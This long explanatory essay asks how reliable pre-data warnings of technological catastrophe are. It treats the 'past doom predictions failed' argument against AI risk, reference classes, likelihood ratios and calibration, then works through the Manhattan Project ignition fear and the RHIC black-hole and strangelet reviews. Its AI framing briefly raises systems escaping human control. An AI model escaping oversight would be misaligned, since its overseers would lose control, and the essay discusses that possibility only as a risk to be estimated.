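# How reliable are warnings of technological catastrophe made before there is data?

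## What an argument-based warning is and how to score one

An argument-based warning is a claim that a technology could cause great harm, made from theory or reasoning before anyone has observed that harm. Physicists have made such claims about bombs and particle accelerators, biologists about spliced genes, chemists about the gases in spray cans, and programmers about two-digit dates. The best-known current warnings concern artificial intelligence (AI), especially the possibility that systems more capable than people could escape human control. Some include probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, and at 2 percent if it advances slowly. "Catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies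 within five years.

Many people think such numbers are far too high. One of their main arguments is that people have always predicted technological doom and have always been wrong, so everyone should lower the probabilities for AI. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) is a clear example, and it cites four predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75 percent of animal species to vanish before 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell warned that oil production would peak around 2022, with human extinction among the possible results. Bailey concluded that fears about AI deserve "a grain of salt".

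Writers still make this argument. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compared a claimed 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade with failed forecasts of a third world war. In October, the Irish Times published a version for general readers, *AI apocalypse?* (2026). In November, Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) compared AI forecasts with the 1970s computer models that projected collapse from overpopulation.

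Written out as an inference, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past warnings of technological catastrophe are alike in some way that matters.
2. Those warnings failed.
3. The warning about AI is another of the same kind.
4. So the warning about AI will probably fail too, and its probability should come down.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post on the same argument, calls this a technically valid but weak induction. How weak it is depends on the premises. The first and third concern the reference class, which is the set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting probability. The second concerns scoring. Bailey's conclusion also recommends a grain of salt without giving a discount factor, the number we multiply a stated probability by to correct for the record of similar claims. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor of 0.1 turns 10 percent into 1 percent.

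It also matters how the list was compiled. Scott Alexander pointed out on the blog Astral Codex Ten that anyone who looks for groundless worries will certainly find some, so a listener learns almost nothing from them. An unbiased survey of past worries would be more informative. A hand-picked list suffers from a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases could not be observed, or were less likely to be remembered, than others. Scares that came to nothing and prophecies that came true both make good anecdotes, so collections of either leave out the dull cases.

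### Counting events and counting arguments

The historical objection is much weaker against an estimate of pandemic risk because that estimate is frequency-anchored, meaning it is a probability based mainly on counts of past events of the same kind. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* uses the simplest version. It starts from three influenza pandemics in a century and takes the rate to be one every 33 years, or about 3 percent a year.

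Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, did the same thing with far more data. They assembled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, stopping at 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments changed how later ones ended. For the 182 with known death tolls, they computed an intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of world population. They fitted a curve to those intensities to estimate the chance that any one epidemic reaches a given intensity, then combined that chance with the number of epidemics starting each year to estimate how often such an epidemic should occur. If epidemics start as often as they did from 2000 to 2019, one as intense as the 1918 influenza should recur about every 400 years, compared with every 91 years at the rate around 1918. One as intense as COVID-19 should recur every 59 years at the recent rate, a chance of about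 1.7 percent a year.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues warn in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that sparse or badly reported history can mislead, especially about the rare, very large events that cause most of the deaths. They therefore simulated a large catalogue of possible outbreaks, using what researchers know about how viruses jump from animals to people and then spread. They put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year. The Center for Global Development, summarising the same line of work, described that as roughly an even chance over 25 years. Two teams with different methods and slightly different measures of severity thus produced estimates within a factor of two of each other.

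Someone who doubts these figures can dispute the old death tolls or the shape of the curve. It hardly matters whether earlier epidemiologists gave false alarms, because we can count the epidemics themselves.

There is no such record of past events for AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can extrapolate from past cases, as car insurers do, or deduce the number from a trusted model. Estimates of asteroid risk use both methods, since astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to relate them to large ones. Without either method, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all AI forecasts are personal judgements, and the spread of estimates gives them some support. In a 2022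 forecasting tournament, the 75th percentile of AI experts' estimates of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 12 percent. The 25th percentile among "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events, was lower by a factor of at least 100.

A skeptic who wants quantitative evidence therefore has to count earlier arguments and check whether they turned out to be right. This is why people discuss the record of past warnings in debates about AI but seldom in debates about influenza. Such a record is weaker evidence than direct data about the hazard, because it is about claims and only indirectly about the world.

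Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also weakens the case for the discount. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes because none of them is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If AI is that unlike everything before it, a list of mistaken forecasts about food and oil shows little about it either. A defender of the discount can reply that the reasoning has to be alike, even if the events are not, but must then explain what mistake the arguments share. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor suggests that people repeatedly leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". Readers can at least check a particular argument for that leap.

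### Four outcomes

The second premise, that the earlier warnings failed, is harder to establish than it looks. A warning can end in any of four ways.

| Outcome | Was the danger real? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Yes | The harm came |
| False alarm | No | No harm, and none would have come even without action |
| Averted harm | Yes | No harm, because people acted on the warning |
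| Untested | Not yet known | No harm, because the conditions for it have not arisen |

Three of the four rows contain the words "no harm", because a catastrophe fails to happen whether the warning was a false alarm, people averted the danger, or nobody built the machine. The standard way to weigh evidence between such hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If we know only that the catastrophe did not happen, the ratio between any two of these three is 1, so the evidence favours neither. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as a calculation, a measurement, or a comparison with people who took no precautions.

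Lists of failed prophecies tend not to distinguish between these three. Landau-Taylor's list in Palladium includes the fear, current around 1972, that industrial waste would make the world uninhabitable. By his own account, engineers then developed scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills, and most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory during the 1970s. The worst version of the fear may always have been wrong, but clean rivers don't show that, because a successful response would also have produced them. The list also includes the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. Landau-Taylor gives a physical reason to doubt that it could have sterilised the Earth, which is that weather spreads fallout too unevenly. The Earth's survival doesn't strengthen his argument, because nobody ever built a cobalt bomb.

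Other entries have been tested. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Bombers did burn cities in that war, but European civilisation survived. Baldwin was right about the mechanism but badly wrong about the scale, so even a tested warning needs a stated threshold of damage before anyone can score it.

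Opponents of the discount often answer with a different list, one of missed dangers, meaning real dangers that people ignored or did not foresee. Alexander's includes tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little until they had done great damage. Such cases are a good reason not to treat an absence of alarm as safety, but they are weaker evidence against the discount than they seem. The argument for discounting depends on what share of warnings were correct, while missed dangers mostly show what share of dangers drew an adequate warning. A smoke detector can miss half of all fires and still be right every time it sounds. Alexander also replies more directly that some predictions of mass death have come true.

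### Forecasts and safety questions

All four of Bailey's examples are forecasts, meaning warnings that call a harm likely or give it a substantial probability. Russell even gave odds. Some warnings are instead safety questions, in which someone asks for a possibility to be ruled out without saying that it is likely. An engineer who asks whether a new bridge could resonate in a high wind has not predicted that it will fall, so the engineer has made no mistake if the calculation shows that it won't resonate.

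Russell's odds gave humanity a 25 percent chance of reaching 2000. A contemporary who put extinction at 1 percent gave humanity a 99 percent chance. Survival therefore favours the contemporary by a likelihood ratio of about four to one, which counts noticeably against Russell, although nobody would have been left to record his success if humanity had died out. If one person puts a catastrophe at one in a million and a rival calls it impossible, they give "nothing happens" probabilities of 0.999999 and 1, so when nothing happens, the result barely favours the rival. It is therefore an error to count a one-in-a-million claim as a failed prediction because no catastrophe followed.

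The open letter of March 2023 that prompted Bailey's article called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its signatories wrote that such systems "can pose profound risks", and that developers should go ahead only once they were confident of managing them. That is close to a safety question. Bailey objected that it demands nearly perfect foresight. This is a fair point to argue about, but it concerns where the signatories put the burden of proof, and four bad forecasts are of little help in settling that. They are more relevant to the claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Bailey also quotes, that if development continues "we are all going to die". A 10 percent estimate is also a forecast, though a milder one.

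The distinction can become an excuse. Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium that careful authors speak only of possible scenarios and so are "never publicly proven wrong", while popular versions of their work drop the caveats. The complaint has some merit. Safety questions are easy to raise, and no government could investigate all of them; Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an alien invasion. Safety questions therefore still need scoring, by standards other than whether the harm occurred. One is whether the person asking described a mechanism that the knowledge of the time had not ruled out. Another is whether anyone could have settled the question, and what resources that would have taken.

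### Calibration

Warnings that do state a probability are usually judged by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to each of twenty unrelated events, about two should happen. If six happen, the forecaster probably underestimates the risks. Having none happen would not show that the forecaster is an alarmist, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that result about 12 percent of the time.

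Smaller probabilities are much harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who cover events of every degree of likelihood. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so exaggerates every rarer danger, some of them enormously. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of the better score. The exaggeration affects only about one forecast in a hundred and barely worsens the score on those, so the difference is easily hidden by chance.

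Overall scores are poorly suited to this because they average the rare events in with everything else. Looking only at the events that were given a 1 percent chance is quicker. A calibrated forecaster would see 300 unrelated events of this kind in a row fail to happen only about one time in twenty, so a run of that length would be decent evidence of exaggeration. But hardly anyone issues 300 unrelated warnings of catastrophe. Getting enough of them means pooling warnings from many people, and then it matters again which warnings are related.

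So far, skill on everyday questions has not provided a way around this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The forecasters did share one large error, which was to underestimate AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts in the field 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That error was about what AI can do, and it doesn't show how dangerous capable systems are.

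Six warnings are useful for testing the discounting argument because they were later followed by very different kinds of evidence. They concerned the ignition of the atmosphere by a nuclear bomb, black holes from particle accelerators, recombinant DNA, the thinning of the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer problem, and self-replicating nanomachines, for which there is still no decisive evidence. These are famous cases, not a random sample of all warnings.

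## Ignition of the atmosphere: a fear answered by calculation

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss how a nuclear bomb might work. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Bethe was an authority on the reactions that power stars. A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Teller already wanted to use one to start fusion, the merging of light nuclei, in a tank of deuterium (heavy hydrogen).

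In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. If its heat could make deuterium fuse, it might make nitrogen fuse too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed and told his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the two men discussing the problem at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. By Compton's later account, they concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not burn.

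Bethe, meanwhile, worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Bethe considered Konopinski's calculations much better than his own. An unpublished report by Konopinski and Teller apparently dates from 1943.

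The project fired its first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe's own worry that morning was that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

Others were less sure. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller had a motive for drawing that contrast, since he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, but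 his remark still suggests that the question had not been completely closed by the time of the Trinity test.

We can now read a version of the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602, which Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. It stayed secret until the 1970s. It probably resembles the wartime reasoning, but nobody outside the project can check how closely.

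### Heat gained and heat lost

A fire spreads when burning material heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether nitrogen fusion could spread through air in the same way.

Most of the air is nitrogen-14, whose nucleus has seven protons and seven neutrons. Two such nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged. To fuse, they must collide fast enough to overcome this electrical barrier or "tunnel" through it, a quantum effect that is very rare at low speeds. Nuclei move faster at higher temperatures. Fusion rearranges their protons and neutrons into new nuclei and releases energy. The reaction that releases the most energy, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Physicists also use this unit for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

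Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so in a small fireball their energy escapes. The calculation's "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. As long as it stays above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it.

The gain takes a few lines to calculate. The number of collisions a nucleus has each second is the density of nuclei, times the target area each one presents, times their relative speed. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" takes the target area to be 2 barns, about the geometrical size of the nuclei (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV. Each reaction uses two nuclei, so half of that energy is counted for each. At a temperature of T MeV, the gain is 0.42√T MeV per nucleus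 per microsecond. The square root appears because speed rises with the square root of temperature. At 10 MeV, the gain is about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

Their main graph plots three curves against temperature:

- the energy gain if the target area is 2 barns at every speed, which ignores the electrical barrier;
- the energy gain if slow nuclei must tunnel through the barrier, using a formula from the physicist George Gamow, which makes fusion far rarer at low temperatures;
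- the energy loss through X-rays.

The loss curve is above both gain curves throughout. At lower temperatures the loss is thousands of times greater, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 forum post that works through the report. But the gap narrows as the air gets hotter, and the safety factor falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The report calls this the "only disquieting feature" of its result.

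A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if it were the only protection. But the calculation followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable", so the true margin was probably larger. More importantly, no bomb could heat the air to anything like 10 MeV, which is about 116 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the air or water around a bomb at roughly one million degrees. A temperature of 10 MeV is about 100,000 times as high.

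The hot region would also have to be large. Alpha particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so they would carry their energy out of a much smaller fireball. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" puts the share that would at 1 percent at most. From these figures, the forum post estimates that Trinity fell short of igniting the atmosphere by a factor of about 100 million.

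The authors considered more powerful future weapons separately. They thought that only bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could produce the dangerous temperatures, and estimated that such a bomb would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. They also thought that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. For these cases they relied on a further source of cooling. As X-rays leave a very large fireball, they hit electrons and take more energy from them, an effect related to Compton scattering. This would stop the reaction even if it had begun to spread.

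The summary at the front of LA-602 says flatly that this makes a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the last page is more cautious. It leaves open a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It also warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

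Bethe's article gave a second argument, which did not depend on the details of a fireball. The elements in air are also abundant in stars, whose centres are at about 20 million degrees, some twenty times hotter than the surroundings of a bomb. Yet even the most likely reactions in ordinary stars take millions of years to use up their fuel. If nitrogen reacted quickly at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, stars would already have burned it. Bethe treated this as supplementary evidence because, as he acknowledged, the temperatures inside stars also come from theory. He also wrote that a detailed new study would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

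### What later measurements found

When Trinity exploded, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. President Truman's decision in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb made the measurement more urgent. According to a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the young physicist Alexander Zucker had a working source of nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons by November 1950. He then built a 63-inch cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral, inside magnets left over from wartime uranium separation. Zucker and his colleague Harry Reynolds fired nitrogen at nitrogen and concluded that the fusion rate was too small for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons, nobody had directly told Zucker and the other experimenters why the data mattered.

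The measured target area was smaller than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. Later work, including measurements from 1976, suggests that the area probably never reaches 1 barn. Halving the area halves the energy gain, so this correction alone raises the worst safety factor from 1.6 to more than 3.

In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, equivalent to 50 million tonnes of TNT, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The explosion was more than 2,000 times as powerful as Trinity and did not ignite the air. This direct test showed that conditions that day fell short of ignition, but not by how much. Measuring the fusion rate was more informative because the result applied to bombs that nobody had built, and a bad result would have given warning without causing a disaster.

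In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory studied what conditions would allow a nuclear detonation to spread through a planet's atmosphere or oceans. They found that Earth's air and oceans could not sustain one under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as Earth's could, but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

LA-602 considered the neutrons produced by nitrogen fusion but, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, omitted the effect of the bomb's own neutrons on nitrogen in the air. Those neutrons turn nitrogen-14 into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the answer, because this reaction could not have ignited anything. But it shows that three capable physicists looking for dangerous reactions in air could miss one that later changed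 the whole atmosphere measurably.

### The "three in a million" figure

Popular accounts often say that the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above "approximately three in one million", and that the result was "slightly less".

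In Buck's version, three in a million was Compton's limit. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist in Illinois, revived the fear in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited the number as the actual probability of ignition. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Horgan, retelling the story, gave the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

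Nobody appears to have calculated such a probability. LA-602 doesn't contain one. Its central result is a ratio of two rates, and a safety factor of 1.6 can't be turned into odds without knowing how likely the inputs are to be wrong, and by how much. Compton does seem to have told Buck that he took the danger seriously. She quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Her article is the only evidence for the number, and Bethe's explanation, that Compton had not seen the calculations, would account for a misunderstanding. Teller used a similar figure in an interview for Web of Stories, where he said that postwar work had improved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". He was speaking loosely and gave no calculation for either number.

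Bethe was right that the laws of physics determine whether air can burn, with no element of chance. But anyone deciding whether to fire Trinity in 1945 had to allow for some chance of a mistake in the theory, the inputs or the arithmetic. Later writers on particle accelerators put that chance into a formula. Bethe himself had once used softer language. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is a sensible description of a strong argument with unmeasured inputs. By the time he answered Dudley, physicists had measured those inputs, and "impossible" was easier to defend.

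### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. They describe the test as the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians.

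The usual explanation is that the designers wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two isotopes (forms) of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Neutrons turn the other isotope, lithium-6, into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a version of this account, in which scientists did not realise how much the lithium fuel would add to the yield. The explanation is neat because it attributes the failed prediction to a single overlooked reaction.

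It is also wrong, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Both work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and they agree that its physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the cross section for one way of making tritium from lithium-7 at 50 thousandths of a barn, and by July the laboratory's estimate for tritium production was 325 thousandths. But when Bates and Chadwick's colleagues simulated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 made little difference to the yield. The Livermore laboratory checked this at their request, using separate codes, and got similar results. Outsiders can't run these codes, but agreement between two laboratories is much better evidence than a story repeated for decades. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations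 had some other flaw, perhaps in how they represented materials under extreme pressure, but think the real cause may never be known.

The Bravo calculation and LA-602 had different purposes, so one failure and one success don't mean that bomb physicists' safety work is as likely to be wrong as right. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, which can be too high or too low. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted a bound. They only had to show that heat loss exceeded heat gain, and they could choose pessimistic values for anything they didn't know.

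Trinity illustrates the difference. The project's scientists bet on its yield, and Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* lists some of their guesses: zero from Norman Ramsey, 0.3 kilotons from Oppenheimer, 8 from Bethe and 45 from Teller. The yield was about 18 kilotons. Bethe's guess was off by more than a factor of two, but he was certain, correctly, that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He could be certain because the argument against ignition would have held at any of those yields.

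The Berkeley group had also made an error about fusion, which Bethe freely admitted. In 1942 its members thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but this turned out to be very difficult. The error made ignition of the air look more likely than it was, because it exaggerated how easily a bomb can start fusion. Deuterium nuclei carry much less charge than nitrogen nuclei and so fuse at much lower temperatures. If a bomb can ignite deuterium, the best available fuel, only with great difficulty, it is very unlikely to ignite air.

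Bravo is still a reason for caution about thin margins. Its yield was more than twice the prediction, and an error of that size in the ratio of heat loss to heat gain would wipe out a safety factor of 1.6, though it would hardly matter to a temperature gap of 100,000. If the case against ignition had depended on the 1.6 alone, Oppenheimer and Compton would have been right to insist on experiments before the test. The cause of the Bravo error is also unknown, so nobody can rule out the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

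### How to score the warning

Teller asked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but he did not predict that it would, so this case should not be counted among failed predictions of doom. He described a definite mechanism, and in July 1942 his colleagues could not dismiss it until Bethe had worked through it. The fear turned out to be a false alarm, and nobody had to change the bomb. Answering the question took a few physicists and, later, one cyclotron, which was very little effort to check a danger that would have killed everyone.

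People also misuse the story in the opposite direction. In a comment on the 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, feared that competition with China would push AI developers into excessive risks. Zhao cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, saying its scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran the test anyway. According to the forum post, however, the theory had been rejected before Trinity. That is mostly right, at least for those who had done the calculations. But Zhao has a point about the order of events, because the project did not wait for the experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary. The people who judged the risk acceptable were also building the bomb.

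In March 1946, when the Navy was planning to explode a bomb under water, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that any argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bethe's article, published that same month, gave other scientists their first chance to examine the reasoning, eight months after Trinity.

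## Black holes and strangelets: a fear answered by astronomical observation

The argument about the safety of particle colliders, unlike the one about the atomic bomb, began in public before anyone had switched the machines on. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The legal scholar Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the dispute to Walter Wagner, who wrote to Scientific American, worried that RHIC might create black holes.

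The magazine printed the letter in July with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek thought black holes were not a credible danger. But he saw a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets, small lumps of a new kind of matter. Although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", journalists wrote about it. That month, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

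### How each would destroy the Earth

The nuclei of ordinary atoms are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists have suggested that strange matter, which would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei have a positive charge, so a negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb them, growing until it had converted the whole planet into a dense ball about a hundred metres across. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm.

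The Brookhaven reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a disaster, all of which would have to hold:

- strange matter is stable in bulk;
- very small lumps of it last long enough to matter;
- a collision of heavy nuclei can make such a lump;
- its stable form has a negative charge.

"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" argued that each condition for a dangerous strangelet was unlikely to be met. Nobody had found stable strange matter anywhere in the universe, and theory suggested that surface effects would make small lumps of it unstable. A stable strangelet would almost certainly have a positive charge. Heavy-ion collisions were also a poor way to make strangelets, and RHIC was less likely to make one than lower-energy machines already running.

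A black hole would destroy the Earth more slowly. If a collider made one that lasted and moved at less than 11 kilometres a second, it could not escape the Earth's gravity. It would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus, so it would fall through solid rock and swallow only the occasional particle in its path. Each particle would make it slightly heavier and let it pull in matter from slightly farther away. Eventually it would pull in whole atoms, and then matter would flow into it continuously.

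In 1999, creating a black hole at RHIC seemed impossible because gravity between particles is so weak. The reviewers estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force.

### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

The main empirical reply to both fears is that cosmic rays have been causing the same kind of collisions that particle colliders produce, and have done so for billions of years. Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that cross space at enormous speeds and hit whatever is in their way. If such collisions could produce something that destroys planets, planets should be disappearing.

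Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 against a third scenario, in which a collision tips empty space into a different state and the change spreads at the speed of light. They counted about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions close enough in space and time for us to have felt the effects. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. (Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later corrected such arguments for the fact that nobody survives to observe a failure.)

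To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Fast iron nuclei hit iron nuclei in its surface about 60 billion times a second, and the Moon has survived some 10²⁸ of these collisions over its lifetime.

But a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever comes out keeps moving forward at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so the product may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up when it hit the Moon, while a slow one might survive. A fast black hole might pass straight through the Moon or the Earth and out into space. In either case, the Moon's survival would be weak evidence that a slow-moving product of a collider is safe.

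Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to close the gap for strangelets by considering the rare, nearly head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet made in such a collision would drift until a forming star swept it up, and would then convert the star into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare.

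This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it reached a star. Dismissing the evidence from the Moon entirely requires assuming that only gold nuclei make strangelets, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues doubted all three assumptions. They ultimately relied on theory and treated the astronomical evidence as additional support.

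### Bounds that sounded safer than they were

Both groups used the survival of the Moon or the stars to set an upper bound on the risk, meaning the highest probability of disaster consistent with that survival. Such a bound can be high simply because too few comparable collisions have occurred in nature. The true risk could be anywhere from zero up to the bound.

The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) showed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that both groups had misread their own numbers. Dar and his co-authors had a main bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of catastrophe in ten years of running, and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, and 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1, so their bound allowed a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth at some point in that period.

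The first version of the Brookhaven review stated that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It also described the CERN theorists' bound as 100 million times lower than safety required. Kent pointed out that a risk 100 million times higher than that bound would probably destroy the Earth within about five years.

Kent then multiplied the bounds by the six billion people alive at the time. The CERN theorists' main bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound in the revised Brookhaven review, one in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. He argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applied to the whole human population, the same standard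 requires a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, two million times lower than the CERN theorists' bound.

De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had been predicting 120 deaths, but Kent said clearly that he was not, and that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. Kent was addressing what the bound could prove by itself. The CERN theorists had presented it as sufficient reassurance, but it is sufficient only if people would accept a risk as high as the bound allows.

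After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the comforting descriptions and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. That fixed the paper, but the government had already allowed RHIC to go ahead, and Kent understood that the decision had relied partly on the first version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

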